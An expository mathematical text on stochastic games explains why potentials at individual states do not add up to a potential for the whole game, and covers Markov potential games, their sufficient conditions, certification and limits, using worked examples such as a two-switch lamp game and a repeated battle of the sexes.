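Fink's theorem requires discounting. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) describes the existence of approximate equilibria as a long-standing open problem for games in which payoffs may depend on the entire infinite course of play. Such equilibria exist in zero-sum games, but there are only partial results for other games.

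### What is lost when interests do not conflict

Outside the zero-sum case, a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose the couple in the battle of the sexes play every evening with a discount factor of 0.9. Always going to the concert is worth 20 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, and always going to the match is worth 10 and 20. If they play the mixed equilibrium every evening, each expects only about 6.7. All three are equilibria in stationary policies, so the game has no single value for either player.

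In a zero-sum game, the players can also choose their optimal policies separately, because any optimal policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal policy of the other. The couple cannot do this, because if player 1 goes to the concert under one equilibrium and player 2 goes to the match under another, they spend every evening apart and earn nothing.

Outside zero-sum games, a state's table can have several equilibria with different values, and Shapley's operator would need a rule for choosing among them. Even when the equilibrium is unique, small errors in the estimates of future payoffs can produce large errors in the current state's values. Suppose player 1 chooses between going to state A and going to state B, neither move gives an immediate payoff, and player 2 has no choice. Player 1 expects to earn 5 from either state onwards, while player 2 expects 10 from A and 0 from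 B. If player 1's estimate for A rises by 0.01, player 1 goes to A, and with γ = 0.9 the game is worth 9 to player 2. If the estimate for B rises by 0.01 instead, player 1 goes to B and the game is worth 0 to player 2. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because player 2's value is always the negative of player 1's, so a choice that hardly matters to one player hardly matters to the other.

Without the contraction, repeated application of the operator need not converge. Sorin therefore looks for a fixed point among policies instead of values, using Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to allow for several best replies. The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but, unlike the contraction argument, not that it is unique or that repeated best replies converge to it.

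### What stationary policies leave out

When players are restricted to stationary policies, each policy is a finite list of probabilities, one for each state and action, and the players' values are ratios of polynomials in these probabilities. The restriction also removes every equilibrium that relies on threats. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium in stationary policies is for both players to defect at every stage, although patient players could sustain cooperation by threatening to punish a defection.

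How much this excludes depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state records whether anyone has defected, "cooperate until someone defects" becomes a stationary policy, so players can use the threat again. In games with a fixed number of stages, the best behaviour usually depends on how much time is left, as Farina notes, and adding the number of remaining stages to the state makes such behaviour stationary too. These additions make the game larger. Recording the last ten joint actions of two players with two actions each would multiply the number of states by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

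## Why a potential at every state does not give a potential for the whole game

When players use stationary policies, a stochastic game can be treated as a one-shot game in which each player picks a policy. A potential for the whole game is a function of all the players' policies that, when one player alone changes its policy, changes by the amount that player gains. If the payoff table at every state has a potential, the obvious candidate is the expected discounted sum of these stage potentials. Leonardos and colleagues give two small games in which this sum is not a potential for the whole game. The cause is the dummy term in each player's payoff, the part that depends only on the other players' actions. It has no effect on anyone's choices in a one-shot game, but it can affect them once actions change the state.

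### Dummy terms over time

Suppose that the payoffs at every state s have a potential φ(s, a). Player i's payoff is then

rᵢ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + dᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ),

where the dummy term dᵢ depends on the state and on what the others do. Discounting these payoffs and adding them up over time splits player i's value into two sums. The first is the expected discounted sum of the stage potentials, which is the same for every player. The second is the expected discounted sum of player i's dummy terms. Grouping the stages by state turns it into

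Dᵢ(π) = Σ N(s) dᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ),

with the sum running over the states s. Here N(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and dᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ) is the average dummy term in s under the others' policies.

Player i cannot change dᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ), the part of its reward in state s that depends only on the other players' policies. It can still change N(s), the discounted number of visits to s, because N(s) depends on everyone's policies. Players cannot change the number of visits in a one-shot game, which has one state and one visit, or in a single matrix game repeated forever, where the discounted number of visits is always 1/(1 − γ).

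The effect on a player's incentives shows up when we compare two actions, a and b, in the same state. Player i's advantage from a over b equals the advantage measured in stage potentials, now and in the future, plus

γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, b)] Dᵢ(s′).

The sum runs over the next states s′, P is averaged over the others' actions, and Dᵢ(s′) is the dummy sum that player i collects from s′ onwards. So the candidate is wrong about an action to the extent that the action leads to states with a different dummy sum.

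A dummy sum that depends on the player's own policy does not by itself rule out a potential, because the part that varies might be the same for all players, and a common part can move into the potential. With two players there is a simple way to check. The stage potentials cancel when we subtract one value from the other, which leaves

V₁ − V₂ = Σ N(s) [d₁(s, π₂) − d₂(s, π₁)].

The game has an exact potential if and only if the difference V₁ − V₂ can be written as f(π₁) + g(π₂), a function of player 1's policy plus a function of player 2's policy. In that case, V₁ − g(π₂) and V₂ + f(π₁) are the same function, which is a potential. In a one-shot game, N(s) is 1 and the difference has this form. In a stochastic game, it usually does not, because the factor N(s) depends on both policies at once.

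A game can have a potential at every state but no exact potential as a whole, even when only one player controls the state. Suppose player 1 decides at the start whether to enter a room. Inside, player 1 earns 1 at every stage if player 2 plays left and nothing if player 2 plays right. Outside, nobody earns anything, and player 2 never earns anything anywhere. Zero is a potential at every state, since no player's action affects its own immediate payoff. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, player 1's payoff from entering is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if player 2 plays left. Suppose the players change strategies one at a time. Player 1 enters while player 2 plays left, player 2 switches to right, player 1 leaves, and player 2 switches back to left. The player making each change gains 9, 0, 0 and 0 respectively. With an exact potential these gains would sum to zero, so the game has none.

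This is the four-cycle test for one-shot games, with policies in place of actions and values in place of payoffs. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) states the test for general closed paths of policies and applies it to a multi-stage prisoner's dilemma, which has a potential at every state but fails the test.

### A lamp with two switches

In the first example of Leonardos and colleagues, no action affects any immediate payoff, yet the players are in complete conflict. The game can be pictured as a lamp with two switches, one for each player. At every stage, each player either flips their own switch or leaves it alone. The lamp changes between on and off if exactly one player flips, and stays as it is if both or neither do. Player 1 earns 2 at every stage when the lamp is on, and player 2 earns 2 at every stage when it is off.

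The payoffs within each state are constant, so any constant is a potential for that state. With both stage potentials set to zero, their discounted sum, which is the candidate potential for the whole game, is also zero. If it were a potential for the game, no player could ever gain by changing policy. Each player's value comes entirely from the dummy terms, and is 2 × N(on) for player 1 and 2 × N(off) for player 2.

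Suppose the lamp starts on and both players leave their switches alone whenever it is off, so each chooses only what to do while it is on. If both leave their switches alone, or both flip, the lamp stays on for ever and player 1 collects 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If only one flips, the lamp goes off after the first stage and stays off. Player 1 then collects 2 and player 2 collects 0.9 × 20 = 18.

| While the lamp is on: player 1, player 2 | Value of player 1 | Value of player 2 |
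|---|---|---|
| leave, leave | 20 | 0 |
| leave, flip | 2 | 18 |
| flip, flip | 20 | 0 |
| flip, leave | 2 | 18 |

In the table, player 2 first switches from leaving to flipping and gains 18. Player 1 then starts flipping too and gains 18, because the two flips cancel. Player 2 goes back to leaving and gains 18. Player 1 does the same and also gains 18, which returns both players to where they began. The gains total 72, so there is no exact potential. As in matching pennies, every step is a gain, so there is no ordinal potential either. The conclusion also holds without the restriction on the players' behaviour while the lamp is off, because a potential over all policies would have to work for these four.

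Leonardos and colleagues also show, by a different argument, that this game has no exact potential. A stochastic game with an exact potential always has a Nash policy in which no player randomises, and this game has no such policy. Whichever action player 1 plays with certainty while the lamp is on, player 2 can choose the action that turns it off.

The two players' values always add up to 20, so subtracting a constant makes the game zero-sum and Shapley's theorem applies. In equilibrium, each player flips with probability ½ in both states, and the game is worth 11 to player 1 and 9 to player 2 when the lamp starts on. The players' interests are directly opposed, however, and learning by small steps does not lead to this equilibrium.

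Suppose that while the lamp is on, player 1 flips with probability p and player 2 with probability q, and that both still leave their switches alone when it is off. The lamp stays on from one stage to the next with probability m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Player 1's value is 2/(1 − γm), and player 2's is 20 minus that. Player 1's slope in p is c(q − ½) and player 2's slope in q is −c(p − ½), where c = 4γ/(1 − γm)² is positive. Together these slopes form a vector at right angles to the line from (½, ½) to (p, q). If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, their distance from (½, ½) therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²c²). They spiral outwards until one player's probability of flipping reaches 0 or 1.

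### A couple who meet again only after a concert

The players in the lamp game want opposite states. In the second example, both players prefer the same continuation, but the game still has no exact potential.

A version using the battle of the sexes from the first section makes the numbers easy to compare. The couple choose between the concert and the match. If both go to the concert, they face the same choice the next evening. After any other outcome, both earn nothing from then on. With γ = 0.9, always going to the concert together is still worth 20 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, while every other pair of fixed choices yields nothing after the first evening.

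| Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs in one evening | Values | Sum of stage potentials | Dummy sum of player 1 | Dummy sum of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concert, concert | 2, 1 | 20, 10 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| concert, match | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| match, concert | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| match, match | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Start with player 1 at the match and player 2 at the concert, and let them switch in turn, player 1 first. In the one-shot game the gains are +2, −1, +1 and −2, which sum to 0. With the continuation they are +20, −10, +1 and −2, which sum to 9. (Going round the other way gives −9.)

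The last column accounts for the entire 9. While player 1 goes to the concert, player 2's dummy term is −1 per evening. Player 2 cannot change that figure, but can choose how many evenings it applies to. It applies for ever if player 2 goes to the concert, for a total of −10, and only once if player 2 goes to the match. Player 2's move to the match therefore gains 9 more than the change in the sum of stage potentials. No other move on the cycle changes the mover's own dummy sum.

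For a general discount factor, the gains sum to γ/(1 − γ). This sum is about 0.1 when γ is 0.1 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so the gap between the game and an exact potential game grows as the players become more patient.

Weighting the players' gains does not give a potential either. Around the cycle, player 1's gains add up to 21 and player 2's to −12, so a weighted potential would need player 1's weight to be 1.75 times player 2's. But the players can also randomise. Suppose player 1 switches between the match and an even mix of the two events, while player 2 switches between the concert and the match as before. Player 1's gains are then +1.82 and +0.50, and player 2's are +0.09 and −2. This cycle would need a ratio of about 1.21, so no pair of weights fits both cycles.

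Leonardos and colleagues' version uses different payoffs. The two players earn 5 and 2 if both choose their first action, in which case play continues, and 1 and 4 if both choose their second. If their choices differ, they earn −1 and −2 when player 1 chooses the first action, and −5 and −4 when player 1 chooses the second. The stage potential for these four outcomes, in the same order, is 4, 2, 0 and −6. The same walk round the four pairs of fixed choices gives gains of +55, −22, +2 and −8. These sum to 27, so this game has no exact potential either.

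Leonardos and colleagues write each player's value as the payoff of a single stage multiplied by N = 1/(1 − γpq), the expected number of visits, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of choosing the first action. N multiplies the dummy terms as well as the potential. Because N contains both players' probabilities, the product no longer separates into a potential and dummy terms.

### Whether the stage potential still has the right sign

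Many arguments need only an ordinal potential, and the stage potential might still be one. Leonardos and colleagues remark that it is one in their second example, and for their payoffs this is correct. Player 1's value rises with p exactly when 12q − 2 is positive, and player 2's value rises with q exactly when 12p − 8 is positive. These two expressions are also the slopes of the stage potential in p and q.

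This agreement depends on the particular payoffs, though. In the one-shot game, player 1 is indifferent when q = 1/6 and player 2 when p = ⅔, and each then expects a stage payoff of 0 under either action. Both players also earn 0 after the game has moved on. At these points, playing another stage of the same game is therefore worth the same as ending it, so the wish to prolong the game cannot affect either player's choice.

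Adding 1 to each player's payoffs in the first state removes this balance. In a one-shot game the addition would not matter, because it would leave the potential and every player's gain from switching actions unchanged. Here it gives both players a benefit from staying in the first state. When player 2 chooses the first action with probability 0.16, player 1's switch from the second action to the first lowers the stage potential from 0.72 to 0.64 but raises player 1's value from 1.04 to 1.12.

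The couple's game has the same problem without any adjustment. Suppose player 2 goes to the concert with probability 0.3 every evening. Going to the match gives player 1 an expected 0.70, after which the game is over. Going to the concert gives 0.60 for the evening, but with probability 0.3 the couple meet again, which brings the total to 0.60/(1 − 0.27) = 0.82. Player 1 gains by choosing the concert, but the stage potential falls from 1.4 to 1.3, so it is not an ordinal potential for this game.

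The couple's game does have an ordinal potential, but a different one. In the one-shot game, player 1 prefers the concert when q is above ⅓, and player 2 prefers it when p is above ⅔. The prospect of more evenings lowers these thresholds to about 0.274 and 0.517. Each threshold depends only on the other player's probability, so the function

(p − 0.517)(q − 0.274)

rises whenever either player's value does. Its saddle is the game's mixed equilibrium, which lies some way from the one-shot equilibrium at p = ⅔ and q = ⅓. Anyone who used the stage potential to predict where learning settles would draw the boundary between the two outcomes in the wrong place.

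This fix is easy because each player has only two actions and the players make a real choice in only one state. The lamp game shows that such a fix does not always exist, even when the payoffs in every state are as simple as possible.

### Shapley's tables with continuation values

Shapley's method replaces the payoff table in each state with a new one that adds the discounted value of the next state to each entry. Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, treat learning in a stochastic game as repeated play of these new tables. Whether potential arguments apply then depends on whether the new tables have potentials, which cannot be determined from the payoff tables alone.

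With the lamp on and both players at their equilibrium policies, the next state is worth 11 to player 1 and 9 to player 2 if the lamp stays on, and the reverse if it goes off. The table of constant payoffs becomes:

| Player 1, player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both leave or both flip | 2 + 0.9 × 11 = 11.9 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| only one flips | 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 | 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 |

This is matching pennies with a stake of 1.8, and it has no potential.

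For any two players and any state, let player 1 switch between actions a and a′ and player 2 between b and b′. The gains in immediate payoffs cancel round the cycle. What remains is

γ Σ c(s′) [v₁(s′) − v₂(s′)],

where v₁ and v₂ are the players' values from the next state s′, and

c(s′) = P(s′ | a, b) + P(s′ | a′, b′) − P(s′ | a′, b) − P(s′ | a, b′).

The number c(s′) measures how much the effect of one player's action on the next state depends on the other's action. In the couple's game, c is 1 for another evening together. The values of that state are 20 and 10 if they always go to the concert, so the formula gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, as before. For the lamp it gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, the sum of four gains of 1.8.

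If only one player controls the transitions, c(s′) is zero for every next state, so the larger tables have potentials whatever the players expect to earn later. Donmez and colleagues prove that their learning rule converges in such games if the immediate payoffs also have a potential at every state.

A stochastic game can lack a potential over policies even when every larger table has one. In the game with the room, every larger table has a potential because player 1 alone controls the state, yet the gains round the cycle of policies summed to 9. This happens because each table holds the continuation values fixed while the players switch actions. When player 2 switches from left to right inside the room, player 2's own value stays the same, but the room's value to player 1 changes, which changes the table player 1 faces at the door. An increase in a table's potential therefore need not carry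 over when the table changes. Proofs for this setting have to control how fast the tables change, and Donmez and colleagues do so by making the revisions of the estimated values progressively smaller.

### How far the obstacle reaches

The difficulty also arises in games with many players. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) considers traffic in which a large population of travellers chooses routes one link at a time. In the static version, a potential exists when travellers on different routes affect each other's costs symmetrically. In the version with states, that symmetry at every stage is not enough, so the paper adds a condition on the transitions. This condition holds, for example, if the transitions do not depend on how the other travellers are spread over the network.

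*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) describes the potential assumption as rigid when players' interests differ, because it then restricts how actions can change the state. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023), Sun, Liu and colleagues first prove their convergence result for one-shot potential games and call the extension to games with states far from trivial.

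Stage potentials do add up to a potential for the whole game in some models with action-dependent transitions. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses a model where each player has its own state, which only that player's actions affect. The stage potential accounts for changes in a player's own state as well as its action. A player's dummy term then depends only on the other players' states and actions, which the player cannot influence, so it remains a dummy term throughout the game.

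## Markov potential games: definition and the games that qualify

Because potentials for the single states do not in general add up to a potential for the whole game, researchers now define the potential directly on the players' values. Leonardos and colleagues call a stochastic game a Markov potential game if each state s has a function Φₛ of the players' stationary policies such that

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φₛ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φₛ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

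for every player i, every pair of policies πᵢ and πᵢ′, and every choice π₋ᵢ by the others. Here Vᵢ(s; π) is player i's value from state s. This is the equation for one-shot games with policies in place of actions and values in place of payoffs. If the starting state is random with distribution μ, averaging both sides gives the same equation for the average value Vᵢ(μ; π) and the average potential Φ_μ(π) = Σ μ(s)Φₛ(π). The weighted and ordinal versions carry over in the same way.

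As in a one-shot game, each player's value is therefore the potential plus a term that depends only on what the others do:

Vᵢ(s; π) = Φₛ(π) + Uᵢ(s; π₋ᵢ).

Conversely, any game whose values split like this satisfies the definition. Uᵢ is a dummy term for the whole game. Since it does not depend on πᵢ, player i's value and Φₛ have the same partial derivatives with respect to player i's own action probabilities. Proofs about gradient learning start from this fact.

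Whether a game qualifies also depends on the policies that the players may use. If the equation holds for a set of policies, it holds for any smaller set, but it may fail for a larger one. For example, a game can fail to qualify when players may react to the whole state but qualify when each may react only to part of it.

### A Nash policy without randomisation

Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has a Nash policy in which no player randomises. They look for it at the maximum of the potential. But there is one potential for each state, and the definition does not guarantee that a policy profile that maximises one also maximises the others. We therefore choose a starting distribution μ that gives every state a positive probability, and maximise Φ_μ.

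Φ_μ has a maximum because it is continuous and the set of policy profiles is closed and bounded. It is continuous because, when the players switch one at a time from a fixed profile to another, Φ_μ changes by the sum of their gains, and these gains vary continuously with the policies.

A profile π* that maximises Φ_μ is a Nash policy from every state. Suppose player i could do better from some state s. With the other players' policies fixed, player i faces a Markov decision process, which has a policy that is optimal from all states at once. Switching to that policy would raise player i's value from s and would not lower it from any other state. Since μ(s) is positive, Vᵢ(μ) would rise, and Φ_μ would rise by the same amount, which contradicts π* being a maximiser.

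If player i randomises in π*, it can switch to a deterministic policy that is also optimal in its decision process. Player i's value stays the same from every state, so Φ_μ stays at its maximum. The other players' values may change, but none of them has a profitable deviation, since that would push Φ_μ above its maximum. The new profile is therefore also a Nash policy. After at most one switch per player, nobody randomises.

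In a game without a potential, switching one player from a mixed strategy to a pure one that earns the same can destroy the equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player facing an opponent who mixes evenly earns the same by always showing heads as by mixing evenly, but the opponent can then do better by changing strategy.

A shorter argument proves only that a Nash policy exists. There are finitely many deterministic profiles, so one of them has the highest Φ_μ. If it were not a Nash policy, some player would have a deterministic optimal reply that raised that player's value from at least one state and lowered it from none. Φ_μ would then rise, which is a contradiction. This argument uses only the signs of the gains, so it also covers ordinal potentials.

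The requirement that μ cover every state matters beyond this proof. If play starts in one state and never reaches another, a player can play badly in the unreached state without lowering their payoff, and the profile still counts as an equilibrium for that start. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* proves, for a wider class of games, that all starting distributions that cover every state give the same equilibria.

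### Earlier definitions

Jason Marden introduced state-based potential games in 2012. Each state has a potential for the immediate payoffs, and this potential must not fall when the state changes while the players keep their actions. When players change their actions to improve only their current payoffs, a change of state therefore never undoes the increase in potential. The condition suits short-sighted players, but it does not provide a potential for discounted values. The lamp game of the previous section meets the condition with a potential of zero in both states, although its players are in complete conflict over the future.

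Sergio Valcarcel Macua and co-authors used the name "Markov potential game" in 2018 for games in which players adjust the parameters of their policies. *Markov Population Potential Game* credits the definition based on values to both them and Leonardos and colleagues. The two groups make different assumptions to obtain a potential. Leonardos and colleagues write that the earlier studies, including Marden's, focused on games with a potential at every state and relied on restrictive extra conditions, such as equal or monotone potentials across states. Their own definition does not restrict the payoffs at individual states.

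In 2021, David Mguni and co-authors proposed a condition on payoffs called state transitivity. It requires that, for any fixed joint action, a change of state alters all players' payoffs by the same amount. *Markov Population Potential Game* calls this restrictive and hard to verify in practice. If each state also has a potential, then under state transitivity every player's payoff can be written as a common term plus a dummy term that does not depend on the state.

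That alone does not give a potential over policies. In the game with the room, let player 1 earn 1 whenever player 2 plays left, inside the room or out, and let player 2 always earn nothing. The payoffs no longer depend on the state, so state transitivity holds, but player 2 can still play left only when player 1 is inside. If player 2's policy is to play left whenever possible, entering raises player 1's discounted payoff by 0.9 × 10 = 9 at γ = 0.9. Suppose player 1 enters, player 2 switches to right everywhere, player 1 leaves, and player 2 switches back. Only the first change affects the payoff of the player who makes it, so the gains around the cycle sum to 9 instead of the 0 that a potential requires. This happens because player 1's dummy term depends on player 2's action, which depends on the state that player 1 controls.

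### Conditions that are enough

If every state has a potential φ(s, a) and no player i can influence its own discounted dummy sum Dᵢ, the game is a Markov potential game. Several conditions rule out such influence.

The simplest Markov potential games, often called team games, give all players the same payoffs. The dummy terms are then zero, and all players have the same value, which is the potential. Players may also receive different fixed amounts on top of the shared payoff, since an extra cᵢ at every stage raises player i's value by cᵢ/(1 − γ) whatever anyone does. The extra amount must be the same in every state, unlike in the lamp game.

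A game can also qualify if its state changes independently of the actions. The expected discounted number of visits to each state is then a fixed number N(s), so player i cannot influence Dᵢ. The potential is Σ N(s) φ(s, π), the sum of the states' potentials weighted by visits. The evenings that alternated between the battle of the sexes and its reverse fit this case once the players treat the type of evening as the state. At γ = 0.9, starting from an ordinary evening, N is about 5.26 for ordinary evenings and 4.74 for reversed ones. The potential is therefore 5.26 times Φ for the policies on ordinary evenings minus 4.74 times Φ for those on reversed evenings. Every profitable change of policy raises this total.

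A stochastic game is easy to analyze when actions affect only current payoffs, because it then hardly differs from a set of one-shot games. Players lose nothing by ignoring the future, so a Nash policy consists of an equilibrium for each state's game.

Leonardos and colleagues also give a condition that allows actions to affect the state. In each state s, Dᵢ must have the same slope with respect to the probability of each of player i's actions. If player i moves in a straight line from one policy to another, the changes in its action probabilities sum to zero in each state, because both policies' probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying these changes by the equal slopes and adding them up gives zero, so Dᵢ stays constant along the line. The condition means that every action player i could take in a state must lead to the same expected future dummy sum. It must hold for all policies of all players,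 so it generally cannot be checked directly from the payoff and transition tables. It restates in terms of slopes the goal that Dᵢ not depend on player i's policy, and it is useful through the special cases that satisfy it.

The most useful of these is the model from the end of the previous section, in which each player's actions affect only its own state, such as the position of a robot or the charge of a battery. Player i's dummy term depends only on the other players' states and actions. If each player chooses its actions based only on its own state, the others' states and actions develop in the same way whatever player i does, and the discounted sum of φ is a potential. The players' interests can differ a great deal, and each player's actions can have long-lasting effects on everyone's payoffs through its own state.

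The restriction on policies is essential. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* claims that separate dynamics and stage potentials suffice even for policies that depend on the whole state. The state-transitive version of the game with the room is a counterexample. Only player 1 moves between inside and outside, and player 2 has no state of its own, but no potential exists if player 2's policy can depend on where player 1 is. The error does not affect the paper's learning algorithm, in which players use only their own observations.

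Brock and co-authors relaxed separateness in 2025. According to *Markov Population Potential Game*, their condition lets players share parts of the state, as long as a change in one player's own state and action does not affect how the others' states move.

### A zero-sum state inside a potential game

A Markov potential game need not have a potential at every state. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a game that begins with matching pennies. In the next state, the players have no choice, and each receives what the other received in matching pennies, divided by γ. They then play an ordinary potential game and return to matching pennies with a fixed probability p₀ at each stage.

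At the start, the winner of the coin game earns 1 and the loser −1. One stage later, the winner receives −1/γ and the loser 1/γ. Discounting multiplies these later payoffs by γ, so each player's total over the two stages is zero whichever sides they showed, and neither has a reason to prefer heads or tails.

Let both players receive the same payoff r in the last state, where r is 4 if both choose left, 3 if one does and 0 if neither does. Each return to this state by way of matching pennies takes three stages, so the value from the last state is

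r / (1 − γ(1 − p₀) − γ³p₀).

With γ = 0.9 and p₀ = ½, the denominator is 0.1855, and always choosing left is worth about 21.6 to each player. Starting with matching pennies is worth γ² times this, or about 17.5. Both players have the same value from each of these two states. From the state without a choice, their values differ only by the fixed amount about to be transferred between them. The game therefore satisfies the definition from every state, although matching pennies does not have even an ordinal potential.

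The construction also works if the last state is any other game with a potential, because the number of visits to it does not depend on the players' actions. If their actions affected p₀, the dummy terms of that state could again prevent the whole game from being a Markov potential game, and Leonardos and colleagues leave that case open. They also point out that the compensating payment need not come immediately. The same cancellation occurs if the players face two states with reversed roles and cannot tell them apart, since they must then behave the same way in both.

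The compensation has to be exact, so games like this one are unlikely to arise by chance. But the example shows that some Markov potential games do not have a potential at every state.

### Linear-quadratic games

In a linear-quadratic game, a standard model in control engineering, the state is a list of numbers that changes linearly with the players' actions, and each player's costs are quadratic. Even the smallest case shows how restrictive the definition of a Markov potential game is when players share a state.

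Let the state be one number x, which starts at 1 and moves to bx + u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the players' actions. Player i uses the linear rule uᵢ = −kᵢx and pays qᵢx² + rᵢu₁² + tᵢu₂² at each stage. Every stage multiplies x by b − k₁ − k₂, so player i's total discounted cost is

Cᵢ = (qᵢ + rᵢk₁² + tᵢk₂²) / (1 − γ(b − k₁ − k₂)²),

provided that the denominator is positive. Otherwise the total is infinite.

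An exact potential requires C₁ − C₂ to have the form f(k₁) + g(k₂). The denominator of C₁ − C₂ goes to zero as k₁ + k₂ approaches the edge of the permitted region, so the difference would normally grow without limit at almost every point of the edge. The sum f(k₁) + g(k₂) cannot do this, because each value of k₁ or k₂ on the edge also occurs well inside the region, where f and g are finite. The game therefore has an exact potential only if the numerator of C₁ − C₂ vanishes along the entire edge, which requires q₁ = q₂, r₁ = r₂ and t₁ = t₂, so that the two players' costs are identical.

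Sara Hosseinirad and co-authors studied the general case and found that when every player observes the full state, the linear-quadratic games with a potential differ only slightly from games with identical interests. They also found that when each player has its own state and observes only that, some potential games have players with different interests.

Two vehicles that try to stay close together illustrate the difference. Vehicle i follows the rule uᵢ = −kᵢxᵢ, and its action moves only its own position xᵢ. Its cost per stage is (x₁ − x₂)² + wᵢuᵢ², where the first term is common to both vehicles and the second is its own fuel cost. Vehicle 1's fuel cost depends only on k₁ and vehicle 2's only on k₂, so C₁ − C₂ has the required form. The common cost plus both fuel costs is a potential, which falls whenever either vehicle changes its rule to lower its own cost.

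### Traffic with a very large number of travellers

*Markov Population Potential Game* adapts the definition to a population so large that one traveller's choice has no noticeable effect on the others. Let xₜ(s, a) be the share of travellers who are in state s and take action a at stage t. The state might be a junction and the action the next road. The definition requires the partial derivative of the potential with respect to xₜ(s, a) to equal γᵗQₜ(s, a), the discounted value of taking that action at that stage. This condition replaces the comparison of values before and after one player's deviation.

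Two conditions together guarantee this. The first is the symmetry of payoffs from the previous section, which gives each stage a potential. The second is that, although extra travellers on a road may change other travellers' chances of reaching the next state, these changes must cancel out on average over the population.

Adding a small amount of traffic to one road shows the reason for the condition on movement. The added traffic changes the sum of the stage potentials through the payoff on that road, the later journeys of the added travellers, and the altered journeys of everyone else. A single traveller considers the first two but has no reason to care about delaying others. If the effects on others' movement do not cancel, the potential includes a term that the traveller ignores. If they do cancel, any profile that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of the potential is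 an equilibrium.

According to the paper, transport applications often satisfy the payoff condition but do not generally satisfy the movement condition. With the payoff condition alone, the same optimisation gives only an approximate equilibrium, in which any two actions that travellers use in a state differ in value by at most some ε. This bound does not cover actions that nobody uses, so a traveller might still gain more than ε by switching to one.

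### Certifying a game

When none of these conditions applies, one can test the players' values directly. These vary smoothly with the players' probabilities, so the criterion for one-shot games with continuous actions also applies here. A potential exists exactly when, for every pair of players, both players' values have the same cross-derivatives with respect to one player's probabilities and the other's. These derivatives are taken along changes that keep each player's probabilities in each state summing to 1.

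With two players this means that the cross-derivatives of V₁ − V₂ must be zero. In the game where the couple meet again only after a concert, the players go to the concert with probabilities p and q, and

V₁ − V₂ = (p + q − 1)/(1 − γpq).

At p = q = ½ and γ = 0.9, the cross-derivative is about 1.5. One such point is enough to show that the game has no exact potential.

Proving that a game has a potential looks much harder, since the equality must hold for every profile. With two players, ten states and three actions each, every player has 20 free probabilities, so there are 400 cross-derivatives to check at each point of a 40-dimensional set. *Markov Population Potential Game* describes a related symmetry condition as difficult to verify because values depend recursively on payoffs and transitions. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) likewise regard the difficulty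 of certifying games and constructing potentials outside special cases as a main obstacle to using the theory.

We can test a finite game with known reward and transition tables by comparing the cross-derivatives at one randomly chosen profile for each starting state. The values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and so are the differences between cross-derivatives, which means each difference is either zero everywhere or nonzero at almost every point. The test therefore gives the right answer with probability 1 if the arithmetic is exact. If the game passes, we can compute the potential at any profile by starting from a reference profile, switching the players to the new profile one at a time, and adding up the change in each player's value when that player switches.

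Checking whether a game has a potential is harder when the payoff and transition tables are unknown, because estimates contain errors and no amount of data can establish that two quantities are exactly equal. A slight error in one payoff can also turn a game with a potential into one without. A modeller therefore either argues from the structure of the problem, using the sufficient conditions, or measures how far the game is from having a potential. Guo and colleagues express this distance as the solution of a linear program with infinitely many constraints, and a distance of zero shows that the game has a potential.

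### How many games qualify

The main objection to Markov potential games, which *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* points out, is that the class is rigid and contains little beyond common interest. Guo and colleagues also criticize the lack of real-world examples that provably belong to it.

The couple's game shows how restrictive the definition is. Suppose play still continues only after both players go to the concert, but the payoffs are arbitrary, and let Δ be player 1's payoff minus player 2's. In the one-shot game, an exact potential requires only that Δ at (concert, concert) plus Δ at (match, match) equal the sum of Δ at the other two outcomes. In the game with continuation, where p and q are the players' probabilities of going to the concert, V₁ − V₂ is the expected value of Δ divided by 1 − γpq, and a potential requires this to equal f(p) + g(q) for some functions f and g.

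Setting q = 0 shows that f is a straight line in p, and setting p = 0 shows that g is a straight line in q. If either line had a nonzero slope, the product (f(p) + g(q))(1 − γpq) would contain a term in p²q or pq², and the average of Δ has no such term. So f(p) + g(q) is a constant A. Then Δ must be A at the three outcomes that end the game and A(1 − γ) at (concert, concert), which gives three equations instead of one. In every game that satisfies them, the two players' values differ by A under all policies, so both players rank all profiles identically. The only games of this form with an exact potential are therefore common-interest games with a fixed payment added.

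Not every stochastic game is this restrictive. Players' interests can differ when the state dynamics are separate, and *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* includes games with non-identical interests in the class. Leonardos and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to ordinal and weighted potentials, which cover some cooperative games that narrowly fail the exact definition. The couple's game, for example, has an ordinal potential. But an ordinal potential has to be found separately for each game, and the proven convergence rates do not carry over.

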